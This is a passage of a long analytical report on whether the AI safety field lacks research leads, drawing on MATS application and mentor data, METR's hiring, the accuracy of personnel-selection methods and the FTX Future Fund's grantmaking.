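Kidd contributed to several of these sources, so they are not fully independent. He scoped and edited the first MATS study and guided the second. 80,000 Hours based its January list on a conversation with him, though it added that other leaders were telling it similar things. He also commented on Zurek's review, and Zurek warned that most of it leaned heavily on Kidd and MATS. Counting each source separately would overestimate how many people have reported a shortage of leads from their own experience.

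MATS also has an interest in the answer. It trains researchers and depends on donors, so a finding that the field needs more well-trained people helps it raise money. Both of its reports ended with an appeal for donations. After the first study, it decided to favour Iterators, who are also the type it finds easier to identify, train and place. But it also published some inconvenient findings. The first study qualified Kidd's claim about research leadership from a year earlier, and the second reported complaints that fellowships of the length MATS offers are too short.

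MATS, its main funder and its mentors also consult many of the same people. Kidd told Haimes that MATS had set up a committee to choose mentors, modelled on the experts Coefficient Giving consulted about grants. Haimes worried that this meant choosing mentors to suit the funder. Kidd denied it and said that for at least two and a half years MATS had made these choices without consulting Coefficient Giving. Even if he is right, a few senior researchers may be advising the funder, helping to choose mentors and telling MATS what the field needs. A funder and an employer who both say that good leads are rare may therefore have learned it from the same people.

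### What employers can and cannot see

Kidd said to The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers tell MATS they have the money and a clear need, "but people are not at our bar". The managers set the bar, so they are surely right that people don't meet it, but they seldom find out whether those people could have led research.

Kidd's explanation for the weak demand for Connectors has a similar flaw. He says almost nobody hires them because anyone good at creating agendas is already famous, and so already has a job or runs an organization. This may well be true of people like his examples, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano. But employers cannot name gifted people they have never heard of, so interviews with them could never turn up a counterexample.

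*New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 interview study, includes some of the people whom employer surveys leave out. It draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven heads of organizations or recruitment specialists. Most of the professionals had heard about the project through an earlier article on the same problem, so people with a complaint were probably more likely to take part. Most of the jobs were outside research, which limits what the study can show about leads. Still, some interviewees had met employers who openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a wrong hire. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage.

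Résumés can mislead, though. One organization in that study gave work trials to people with impressive résumés in operations and found them "surprisingly underperformant", while another candidate, whose background seemed a worse match, did excellently. Employers can fairly cite the first group when critics say that employers turn away strong applicants. But the other candidate supports the critics, because stricter résumé screening would probably have ruled that person out before the trial.

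Unlike outsiders, employers and mentors know how people perform under supervision. A paper from a fellowship doesn't show how much of the thinking came from the mentor, but the mentor knows who chose the question and who needed help whenever an experiment failed. Kidd also sees fellows with earlier research experience do much better at MATS than those without it. So when people who have supervised dozens of juniors say that most of them are not yet ready to run a program, their judgment should count for more than a critic's list of strong résumés. It is good evidence that people need time to become research leads, though it can't show how many of those juniors would be ready after three more years of practice.

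Employers know this only about the people they accepted. The complaint about fellowships also gives employers reason to doubt their rejections. If three months of working with someone is too short to judge their independence, a résumé and a few hours of tests are hardly enough to rule them out.

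## What applications, rejections and vacancies show

Marius Hobbhahn argued for new organizations in 2023, while Apollo Research, the AI evaluation group he had just founded, was in the middle of a hiring round. He estimated that many more candidates met a reasonable bar than Apollo could hire, and that someone could have started a handful of new groups from its applicants alone. Apollo had no track record yet, so he expected better-known employers were turning away even stronger people.

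### Hobbhahn's estimate and his replies

Hobbhahn's guess that talent exceeded places by 2 to 20 times came from impressions like these. He admitted that he had no solid method and hoped someone else would do the estimate properly. He also kept some of his figures private, so others can't check the estimate.

Suppose there are 100 research jobs. At the low end of the range, 200 people could do useful work within a month of starting, leaving 100 without jobs. At the high end, 2,000 people could do useful work within six months if they had decent mentoring, leaving 1,900 without jobs. If each lead supervises ten people, the most Hobbhahn mentions, employing everyone would take 10 more leads in the first case and 190 in the second. A larger surplus of junior researchers therefore means a larger shortage of leads, unless people who have never led can fill the gap.

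Hobbhahn thought untested people could lead. To the objection that the field lacked great agendas and people able to carry them out, he replied that this was technically true but ignored where agendas come from. People usually develop one after years under a mentor or in academic research, and the big AI companies tend to hire people with that experience, who then rarely start anything. A funder who waits for founders with a great agenda will therefore wait a long time, so much depends on untested people, who could start from a borrowed agenda. He added that existing organizations usually have projects they would like somebody else to take on.

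He agreed with the other common objection, that the field currently lacked mentors. But he thought many fairly junior people would already mentor well, because they had managed people in another field or had good research intuitions. Many of the most capable mentors worked at big AI companies, where they had plenty of computing power, strong colleagues and high pay, but little reason to spend time on newcomers. New organizations would give more people a place to learn mentoring by doing it.

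The best reply to this came from a commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, who argued that founders must keep judging what is worth doing, usually with no mentor to defer to and often with no clear signal when they are wrong. The commenter thought this applied even to groups working within an existing agenda, and expected most attempts to found groups in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally) to fail. If that is right, borrowing an agenda leaves a new lead with more of these hard judgements than Hobbhahn supposed. In 2023, hardly any of the people Hobbhahn had in mind had had a chance to show whether he was right.

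Hobbhahn was more convincing about how employers chose. In most industries, employers expect a new hire to contribute little for the first few months and treat the cost as an investment. AI safety groups had so many applicants that they could afford to hire only people who would be useful from the first day. Hobbhahn thought this was comfortable for the employers but bad for the field. One reader of his post had asked people at several groups why they didn't just hire more, and concluded that growing an organization is much harder than it looks from outside because each new person adds coordination work. If that explanation is right, the rejected applicants may well be excellent, and the groups lack the capacity to manage them.

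### Thousands of applications and some empty places

By 2026 there were better figures, at least for junior researchers. Zurek reported in a review of hiring needs that many research fellowships accepted fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish such programs in 2026. That is at least four times the number of people Hobbhahn assumed were working full-time on alignment in 2023.

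The same person can apply to several programs, so an acceptance rate below 3 percent can overstate the share of people who end up without a place. If every program accepted exactly 3 percent, 2,250 places would mean 75,000 applications. If each applicant sent five, a number invented for illustration, there would be 15,000 applicants, and 15 percent of them would get a place. Nobody can turn these rates into a count of unused talent without knowing how many people apply to more than one program.

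MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 got far enough to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7 percent of all applicants. The other 63 went on a waiting list, so for every two people who received an offer, there was one more whom at least one mentor had thought worth ranking.

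When MATS was accepting about 15 percent of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety research, who couldn't find anything better. Kidd and Hobbhahn disagree about leads, so their agreement about juniors carries some weight. The rejection of such proficient applicants also fits Kidd's view that there are too few people to supervise them.

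A rejection from a program like this is weak evidence about the applicant. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* analyzed 59 fellows from the previous round and found that reviewers' scores for their applications explained about 18 percent of the variation in their mentors' later ratings, a correlation of about 0.43. The scores would probably have predicted more across all applicants, including the weakest, but a formula fitted to only 59 people usually looks more accurate than it is. Either way, some of the applicants just below the line would have done better than some of those just above it. The mentors were also rating a few months of supervised work, so even scores that predicted those ratings perfectly would not have shown who could lead research.

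Zurek also found that many fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for. This looks like strong evidence for the employers' side, since a program that leaves a place empty despite thousands of applications apparently found nobody else good enough. Zurek cautiously suggested something similar about policy fellowships, where the empty places might mean that few applicants met the basic requirements.

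A place can also stay empty because many fellowships tie each place to a particular mentor. If thirty good applicants want to work on one mentor's topic and none of them suits another's, the first mentor turns most of them away while the second has a place to spare. This happened on a small scale at MATS in the winter of 2024–25, when it aimed for 80 fellows and ended up with 77. Some mentors took fewer people than MATS offered them. MATS offered the spare places to other mentors and brought in more from its waiting list, but could not fill them all. It doesn't say whether the mentors who took fewer people disliked the applicants or were short of time.

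Hurried reading of applications can also leave places empty. Zurek pointed out that a program with thousands of applications can give each one only a few minutes. A reviewer who is unsure will find it easier to say no, because a mentor given a bad fellow will complain, whereas nobody hears about a good applicant who went elsewhere. An empty place therefore shows that the program chose to leave it empty rather than accept the next person on its list. Zurek suggested telling strong applicants that they had met the bar and missed out only for lack of room, and letting near misses go straight to the interview stage at similar programs. If those programs accepted most of the near misses, it would be hard to argue that the first program had run out of good applicants.

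The number of new fellows affects how many leads the field needs, although none of these figures is a count of leads. If half of the 2026 fellows took technical research jobs and each lead supervised ten of them, the field would need 100 to 125 more leads just to supervise them. A training program can therefore meet its own goals and still worsen the shortage of leads.

### People who offered to mentor

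The closest thing to a count of would-be leads is the number of people who apply to be MATS mentors. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, and MATS ran the program with 57. For summer 2026, MATS announced 100 mentors but did not say how many had applied.

| MATS round | Would-be mentors | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
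| Winter 2023–24 | – | 20 | 63 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (announced) | – | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

The number of MATS mentors grew fivefold in two and a half years, while the number of fellows did not quite double. This suggests that a lack of willing mentors was not holding the program back. The 87 people who applied to mentor in the winter of 2024–25 wanted 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to take 80.

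Part of the growth may come from using the word "mentor" more loosely. In 2026 the largest group of mentors, which MATS calls the megastream, pooled researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere. Dozens of them pitched projects to the fellows at the start, and a project could have a main mentor and several co-mentors who came to meetings as needed. A co-mentor who joins a few meetings does much less than a mentor who supervised three fellows alone in 2023.

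MATS has described how it chose its mentors for the winter of 2024–25. It listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and got 12, from nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations. Each adviser rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in the adviser's own area, and the typical applicant had four ratings. MATS accepted nearly everyone who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some people who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisers were biased.

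MATS set those cut-offs partly to get high-quality mentors and partly to end up with about 80 fellows. A rejected applicant who averaged 6.5 may therefore have been able to supervise. MATS might have accepted that applicant if it had had money and desks for 120 fellows.

The ratings also covered research directions as well as people, because MATS wanted expert opinion on both. It accepted 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control, which includes the kind of work Redwood does, but only 7 of 24 in interpretability. The gap is more likely to have arisen because the advisers thought the program already had enough interpretability work, or valued it less, than because interpretability researchers were worse mentors on average. A strong would-be lead in a crowded area could therefore be rejected for a reason that had little to do with their ability to lead.

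Outsiders have had trouble judging the advisers' decisions. At first MATS published only the number of advisers in each area, and a reader complained that nobody could audit the process from those totals. Kidd defended anonymity by comparing it with peer review at academic journals. MATS later named ten of the twelve, including Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda and Hobbhahn. They are well-informed judges, and they are also heads or senior members of the groups that do the hiring. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, advisers choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows. A researcher whom the advisers underrate therefore also misses a chance to practise supervising fellows.

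MATS could test its standard for selecting mentors with records it probably already has. It accepted some mentors with ratings between 5 and 7, and it collects feedback on returning mentors from fellows and research managers. If fellows did about as well under the lower-rated mentors as under the others, the advisers' ratings would be a poor reason to turn people away. If they did clearly worse, the employers' caution would look justified, at least for mentoring.

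Still, turning away mentors cannot explain most of the rejections of juniors. If MATS had accepted all 115 would-be mentors in 2025, and each had taken as many fellows as the previous winter's mentor applicants wanted, there would have been about 295 places. About 87 percent of the 2,203 people who applied the following summer would still have gone without one. Supervision for junior researchers is therefore scarce relative to demand, however the advisers select mentors.

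It is harder to estimate from these figures how many people could lead. A MATS mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week over 10 to 12 weeks, and research managers help when a project gets stuck. A lead has to keep finding new projects.

Many of the would-be mentors whom MATS turned down in 2025 probably already had research jobs, and some were probably leading teams, so most were not unemployed leads. The leads with the largest teams may never apply, because they already have enough people to supervise. The count could therefore be too high or too low. Still, it suggests that by 2026 at least a hundred people were willing to supervise short safety projects and good enough for MATS to let them. The claim that leads are scarce therefore has to be about moving from supervising such a project to running a program for years.

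### METR's money and its open posts

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests what advanced AI models can do on their own and how dangerous that might be. It has become the standard example of an employer that has money but can't find people to hire. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR had raised a lot of money but was struggling to find enough researchers, and that the problem was talent. At the time, METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months.

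Paying 35 people the highest advertised salary would cost about $17.6 million a year. The new commitments alone would cover that for four years, excluding benefits, computing and office costs, so Barnes's claim that money was not the limit is easy to believe. METR has also grown slowly for an organization in such demand. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit in April 2026. If both round numbers are about right, it had added perhaps five people by the time of the Business Insider report.

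A job advertisement that stays up for months is weak evidence of an unfilled post, because one advertisement can cover any number of posts, and an employer that always wants good researchers has no reason to take it down after hiring one. A job board listed METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), at $285,548 to $503,116, from March until at least June, and METR hired during those months. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits "strong interest from candidates" and donors' support for a set of excellent new researchers, some from top doctoral programs.

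That seems to contradict what Barnes told Business Insider. The report is addressed to METR's supporters, who like to hear that their money is helping METR find good people, so it may be a little optimistic. Both statements could also be true, since METR might attract plenty of gifted people fresh from a doctorate and still lack experienced researchers who can decide what it should measure next. It isn't clear from either statement which kind of researcher is missing.

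METR's job advertisements cannot settle that point, because METR no longer advertises for leads separately. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* combines the post of research stream lead with the engineering and scientific posts, and earlier applicants for any of them needn't apply again. A count of vacancies for leads would now include none at METR, regardless of how many leads it wants to hire.

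It is also unclear whether METR's pay has risen, as Arrow and Capron would expect in a dynamic shortage. In 2024 METR offered a research scientist between $158,000 and $365,000. The bottom of the 2026 range is 81 percent higher and the top 38 percent higher, but the 2026 post seems to cover a wider mix of jobs. METR was also already advertising another post at up to $555,000 in 2024, so the most it would pay someone exceptional may hardly have changed.

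But if METR does have half a million dollars a year for a researcher it cannot find, the reason may be that very few people can do the work. METR has to invent ways of measuring abilities that AI models did not have a year earlier, and perhaps only a few dozen people anywhere do this well. Most of them would already have good jobs, and a higher offer would only move them from one safety group to another.

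A very high hiring bar would look the same from outside as a real shortage. METR may put candidates through a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and a paid trial that typically lasts about two days, which is more than most employers do. But some employers told MATS that three months is too short to judge a researcher's independence. If they are right, two days is certainly too short, and an employer will rely on a candidate's record instead. Most people who could lead but haven't yet will then fail, and METR will honestly report that it cannot find anyone.

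Competition from AI companies could also leave the posts open, even if the ability is fairly common and METR's bar is reasonable. METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but base salary is only part of what those companies pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company offers $450,000 in salary and $500,000 a year in shares. METR's top salary of $503,000 would be higher than the company's salary but only about half of its total pay. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* advises nonprofits to raise salaries to make up for missing shares and bonuses, and points out that foundations already give their own staff high job security. For a researcher with a family, a nonprofit's dependence on its next round of grants may matter as much as the pay. If competition from AI companies is keeping the posts open, METR's shortage would be partly Folk's controlled-price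 kind, even at $503,000.

METR's needs are also growing. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes as saying that METR and similar groups felt "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. They were struggling to build tests fast enough, read the companies' safety claims and run all the evaluations that companies and governments requested. With that much work, METR would be short of people even if it hired everyone who met its bar.

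A few numbers from METR's own hiring could do much to separate these explanations. If candidates turn down a large share of its offers and go to AI companies, competition is a big part of the problem. If most accept but METR makes very few offers, either the ability is rare or the bar is too high. To tell which, somebody would have to find out what candidates who failed the two-day trial were doing three years later. If many were leading research elsewhere, METR would have reason to lower its bar.

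METR also has the money to try people out, as Hobbhahn recommends. Ten candidates on a year's trial, at the top of its pay range, would cost about $5 million. But if each trial took a fifth of an established lead's year, the ten would take two years of leads' time. An organization of 35 people might have seven such leads (another invented figure). More than a quarter of their time would then go to people who might not work out, while companies and governments waited for METR's evaluations.

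## How hiring criteria sort candidates and what they miss

Advertisements for research leads give little support to the complaint that AI safety employers pass over capable people who lack a doctorate. FAR.AI's *Research Lead* states that a doctorate isn't required, OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* accepts other degrees, and Palisade Research's *Research Lead* doesn't mention degrees.

| | FAR.AI | OpenAI | Palisade Research |
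|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Not required | Any relevant degree | Not mentioned |
| Experience in AI safety | Needed, but no set number of years | Four years or more | A useful extra |
| Experience of leading | A team, students or fellows; informal leadership counts | Large research efforts | Engineering or research teams |
| Paid trial | Five days | None listed | One day, then one to two weeks |

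Other employers are similar. Faculty, a British AI company, calls a doctorate "great, but certainly not necessary" for a lead research scientist. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of its technical staff have doctorates, about half had no previous machine learning experience, and some never went to college. Half is still a very high share, and the figure covers all technical staff, not just leads. A doctorate probably helps most by giving people several years to build a research record and supervise students, both of which FAR.AI counts.

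The stricter requirement is now experience in AI safety. Someone with four years in the field in late 2026 must have started by late 2022, when few people worked in it. OpenAI also counts work on robustness and fairness, which makes the pool larger but would still exclude a physicist who has run a laboratory for ten years. FAR.AI doesn't want new entrants, though it accepts sustained independent work as experience. Palisade asks for six years of technical work and a record of leading teams. Its leads can pick projects from an existing backlog, so they have less need to arrive with an agenda. An engineering manager who had never worked on safety might therefore get an interview at Palisade but not at FAR.AI.

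FAR.AI's process takes a candidate about 50 hours, most of it in the paid trial. Applicants send two or three pieces of work, with a note on their own contribution, and a statement of the research they would pursue. Those who pass the review have a one-hour call, give a talk to the research staff, have two interviews and then do the trial. FAR.AI calls their referees near the end. It directs people without leadership experience to a research scientist post on an existing agenda, but someone who has supervised fellows can qualify as a lead without having held the title. This partly answers the complaint that lead roles are open only to people who have already had one.

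### Why a trusted reference counts for so much

Job advertisements list what employers look for but not how much weight they give each criterion. In its late 2025 interviews, MATS found that having worked with the candidate, or hearing strong praise from a trusted colleague who had, was by far the strongest signal, ahead of credentials, job interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

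Employers want what MATS calls a calibrated reference, which comes from someone whose praise they know how to interpret. As an invented example, suppose that five of every 100 junior researchers could become leads. A mentor whom employers know calls three of those five exceptional, along with two of the other 95, so a person she praises has a 60 percent chance of being a potential lead. A professor praises all 100, so a person he praises still has only a 5 percent chance. An employer can reasonably act on her reference and ignore his.

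But candidates can get the mentor's reference only by working with her, and few people have the chance. Only 5.7 percent of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 received an offer. A researcher from a lab unknown to safety employers may have an equally honest and discerning referee, but the employers have no way to tell. They also can't fully assess the mentor's judgment, because they see how the people she praises do after being hired but rarely see what became of capable people she overlooked.

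Employers who rely on the same referees are also more likely to all miss the same capable candidate. Suppose each of five employers has a one-in-four chance of recognizing such a candidate. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them will is 76 percent. If all five call the same referee and follow her advice, the chance stays at 25 percent. In a field this small, one senior researcher's low opinion could keep someone out of most of the available jobs.

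Some of MATS's interviewees wanted mentors to write a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare evaluations from mentors they don't know, which would help fellows with less famous mentors but not people who never got a fellowship. Meanwhile, AI-written applications are making employers rely more on people they know. In the 2026 interviews with people who run or recruit for safety organizations, one recruiter described applicants who couldn't talk about the experience on their own résumés during a call.

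Personal acquaintance has therefore largely replaced the doctorate in hiring, at least for early-career researchers. It is less clear how far this is true of leads, who have more published work for an employer to judge. If FAR.AI follows the process it describes, a bad reference can rule out a candidate, but a good one cannot make up for a weak portfolio.

### How accurate the usual methods are

Psychologists measure a selection method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance at work. A correlation of 0 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they rank people perfectly. For decades, many employers relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which reported correlations of about 0.5 for several methods. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the true figures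 are considerably lower.

The error came from an adjustment for people missing from the sample. Researchers can compare test scores with job performance only among people who have the job. If an employer hired on the test, nobody in the sample has a low score, so the test looks less accurate than it is. Hiring only the top half, for example, shrinks the spread of scores to 60 percent of its original size, so researchers would raise the correlation by about two thirds to compensate. But in roughly 80 percent of studies, researchers gave the test to existing staff whom the employer had hired in some other way. Earlier researchers applied the large adjustment to these studies too, although Sackett and colleagues calculated that the right adjustment for them is generally under 10 percent.

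Other psychologists objected that the large adjustment can be right for existing staff too. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) agreed that it can be, but only if the employer was very selective and had hired on something closely resembling the new test. They thought few of the studies fitted that description.

The table applies their figures to the earlier example, in which 50 of 1,000 applicants could lead and the employer gives 68 people a trial. The earlier estimates are Schmidt and Hunter's, except the one for six methods combined, which Sackett and colleagues calculated mainly from correlations other researchers compiled in 2011. The last two columns assume that scores and ability both follow a bell curve, and that the 50 who could lead are the most able 5 percent of applicants.

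| Method | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate | Capable people accepted | Capable people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | – | 0 | 3 | 47 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 4 | 46 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 7 | 43 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 10 | 40 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 12 | 38 |
| Six methods combined | 0.66 | 0.61 | 19 | 31 |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers by a fixed scheme. It is the best single method on the list, but it would still miss 38 of the 50 capable candidates. The invented employer in the earlier example found 30 of them, which would require a correlation of about 0.8, well above any in the table. Real employers probably miss more capable people than that example suggested.

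A correlation of 0.42 also gives an employer only limited help in choosing between two people. If two applicants are picked at random, the one with the higher interview score will be the better performer about 64 percent of the time. Scores are even less useful for separating applicants near the cutoff. In the example, the applicant in 68th place, who gets the last trial, has a 13 percent chance of being able to lead, while the applicant in 100th place, whom the employer rejects, has an 11 percent chance. Even the top scorer probably can't lead, because the ability is so rare in the example.

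Employers can reasonably reply that trying out the person in 100th place would fail eight times in nine. But the calculation strengthens the case for a lower bar. With the very accurate screen in the earlier example, a lead found among the near misses cost almost four times as much as one from the first group. With a structured interview, the first 68 trials would find a little over 12 leads at about $1.6 million each, and another 86 would find a little over nine more at about $2.8 million each, which is less than twice as much. An employer who thinks $1.6 million well spent therefore has less reason to stop at 68 trials than it would with a better screen, unless it has run out of supervisors.

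The low figure for experience weakens the case for requiring four or six years of it. However, most of these studies compared people who already had the job, so they are probably weak evidence about the difference between some experience and none. Employers therefore have better grounds for requiring a first year in the field than a fourth.

Averages also hide how much a method's accuracy varies between employers. For structured interviews, the middle 80 percent of the estimates run from 0.18 to 0.66. Sackett and colleagues think part of the spread comes from how carefully employers design their methods. They also found that the most accurate methods tend to be specific to the job, such as tests of job knowledge and samples of the work. These methods suit only people who already know the work. A good test of judgment about safety research would therefore favour insiders, even if the employer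 designed it fairly and many outsiders could learn what it covers within a year.

References are missing from the list, so these figures cannot settle whether AI safety employers are right to trust them above everything else.

### Why leads are harder to check

A company that hires hundreds of people for the same job can compare their test scores with their performance and drop the tests that don't predict it, but a safety organization with 40 staff hires too few research leads to do this.

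Supervisors are worse at judging managers than at judging other staff, which is part of the difficulty. The reliability of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between people. Sackett and colleagues cite an average reliability of 0.46 for ratings of managers and 0.61 for everyone else. A structured interview with a true correlation of 0.42 with job performance would then have a correlation of only about 0.28 with ratings of managers (0.42 × √0.46). An employer would need to rate about 95 leads to have an 80 percent chance of telling that correlation apart from zero. With 20 leads, luck alone could make the same interview look worthless or excellent.

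Ratings of research leads are probably even less reliable. A software manager's team either ships a product or doesn't, but it may take years to see whether a research lead chose a good direction, and good researchers may go on disagreeing about it. An employer cannot wait that long to decide whom to hire next.

Paid trials avoid some of this by letting the employer watch the person work. But psychologists distinguish between what people can do at their best and what they usually do. Sackett and colleagues illustrate the first with soldiers repairing a broken radio while an observer ticks off each step. A five-day trial is much closer to that than to running a team through a year in which two projects fail. FAR.AI's statement of research direction tests the ability to choose what to study more directly, because candidates must explain why their agenda would matter. But a candidate may do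 well by arguing persuasively for a poorly chosen agenda.

All this applies equally to the critics' judgment. Someone who says a rejected friend would have made an excellent lead usually has less evidence than the employer did.

### What experienced applicants met

The fullest account from applicants comes from the 2026 interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter AI safety. They averaged 15 years of experience, and some had more than 30, in fields such as technology, law, government, healthcare and consulting. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change.

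One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. The applicant said a more senior job in another industry would have demanded less. Another applicant completed weeks of tests, then met a final interviewer who was unfamiliar with that work. Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered. A product specialist heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Seven candidates came to feel that carrying on was unsustainable, and five turned to building something of their own.

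The hiring side's accounts are more damaging because they came from people with no grievance. Five described questions that were meant to test applicants' values but in practice tested how well they knew the community: the events they had attended, the programs they had taken and the vocabulary they used. A person can learn the vocabulary in a few weekends without caring about the risk, while someone who has worried about the risk for years might never have heard the terms. Three organizations admitted that they had trouble assessing credentials from outside the field.

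This is good evidence of filtering, but mostly for jobs in operations, policy or communications. Nobody tested whether any of the 18 could lead research, and a background in law or consulting gives little reason to expect that they could.

Some of the difficulty in judging experience from other fields probably carries over to research leads, because the same small organizations hire them. A hiring manager who can't evaluate a career in government may do no better with one in industrial research. A professor of machine learning would have an easier time, since safety researchers can judge the professor's papers directly. The people most at risk of being overlooked are those who have led good technical work that they couldn't publish, for instance at a company or a government laboratory.

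### Whether seniority elsewhere counts

Employers can reasonably reply that running a team well in another field does not teach anyone which safety research is worth doing. Several people at safety organizations had earlier told the interviewers they thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for an operations or management job in weeks. A former head of an Australian and New Zealand AI safety group doubted even that. He thought it would take a great deal of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who said otherwise had low standards. He argued that people in the field have very different ideas of how AI could go wrong, and that a newcomer who learns each one as a few bullet points only seems to understand them.

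His objection is much stronger for research leads than for the jobs under discussion, because a lead who misunderstands a threat will choose the wrong projects. An operations director with the same misunderstanding can still run a payroll.

Organizations have had both good and bad experiences with hiring outsiders, though few of these cases involve research. One organization hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions, and reported that the newcomer learned enough within weeks and made a very large difference. The organization whose work trials revealed weak candidates with impressive operations résumés had the opposite experience. Some doubts about outsiders are stereotypes. Several people told a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety work, though her job had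 often required her to tackle new problems with too little information.

Job advertisements suggest that employers do value seniority gained outside AI safety when someone else chooses the research. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, which invites expressions of interest in future posts, asks for at least two to five years of managing technical teams and lists familiarity with interpretability as a bonus. The manager works alongside a research lead. FAR.AI's *Head of Engineering (Research)* says most candidates will have managed technical teams for five years or more. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* is open to product and project managers from technology companies.

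The UK's AI Security Institute goes further and seeks out researchers from other fields. AISI's *Research Manager, Alignment* describes a team that includes complexity theorists and game theorists. The institute expects the manager to find and recruit particular people, "often world-leading experts in their domain". These recruits don't have to work out alone how their subject bears on AI safety, because a workstream lead and the institute's research directors already know the field. That support makes outside talent much easier to use, but recruiting particular people favours those who are already eminent and misses equally able researchers whom nobody at the institute has heard of.

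Hiring experienced laboratory heads from other fields to manage safety teams could test employers' claim that outsiders lack the judgment to set research directions. Over two years, such a manager would see every week how the team's research lead chooses between projects. If many of these managers went on to set good research directions of their own, that would show that outsiders can learn this judgment on the job.

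## What happened when funding rose and fell

Funding for AI safety research has risen and fallen sharply since 2022. The number of people able to lead that research cannot have changed nearly as fast, so each swing is a rough test of whether a lack of money was holding them back. If capable founders were only waiting for a grant, new groups should have appeared within a year or two of a rise, and funders should have had to reject good ones after a fall. If almost nobody was waiting, funders should have had money left over when funding was high.

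The rise and fall in funding is a rough test because the applicants changed too. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind a large new fund, went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Interest in AI safety then grew just as a major source of funding disappeared.

### The abundance of 2022

For some years before 2023, grantmakers mostly said they had money left after funding every promising project they could find, according to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a post from July 2023. The FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022, added to this surplus. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million.

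The Future Fund's open call was close to an ideal test of whether founders were waiting for money. The fund published a list of projects it wanted someone to start, kept the form short, advertised widely and decided most cases within about two weeks. It received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69, though it accepted a much higher share of those that fitted its main priorities. It had hoped to attract founders from neighbouring fields, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about risks to humanity's survival but didn't yet work on them. Hardly any came, and in its June 2022 update the fund rated this result worse than expected. Most of the applications it liked came from people who already worked on its subjects or belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money.

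That is weak evidence against a large reserve of outside founders. The call was open for only three weeks, which one reader of the update thought too short for someone with a full-time job and no contacts in the movement to work out a fundable plan. Another reader, who followed FTX's founder on Twitter, first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. The call also covered topics from pandemics to space governance, and only 15 of its 69 grants concerned AI.

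The fund's scores are more informative than its acceptance rate. First reviewers gave about 340 applications (20 percent) at least 6 out of 10, meaning they deserved fairly close consideration. The fund accepted about 61 of those (18 percent) and rejected roughly 280. It funded only about five of the roughly 390 applications that scored at least 4 but less than 6. The later careers of the people behind the 280 near misses would help show whether the bar was too high. A reader suggested comparing projects just above and just below the funding cutoff a few years later, or approving some borderline applications at random. The fund collapsed before it could try either.

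It had more success with regranting, in which it gave over 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. Its staff checked the proposals mainly for possible harm and usually answered within 72 hours. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants, worth about $31 million. The fund thought it would otherwise have missed most of these projects, and that they were about as good as those it found by other means. One regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and recommended a grant. The fund approved it within a day, in time for the student to choose biosecurity over a law firm. This supports the filtering explanation, because people with local knowledge found candidates that the fund's staff had not.

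But few of these grants could have immediately turned anyone into a research lead. Of the 168 grants, 110 were for less than $50,000. The regrantors made 60 grants in AI, worth $11 million, and $5 million of that went to Ought, an existing group that was building an AI research assistant. The other 59 averaged about $100,000. One paid a researcher $37,500 to work on AI safety, and more than 20 gave students between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer projects, mostly in AI safety. Grants of that size pay for one person's time but not a team, though they might produce leads several years later.

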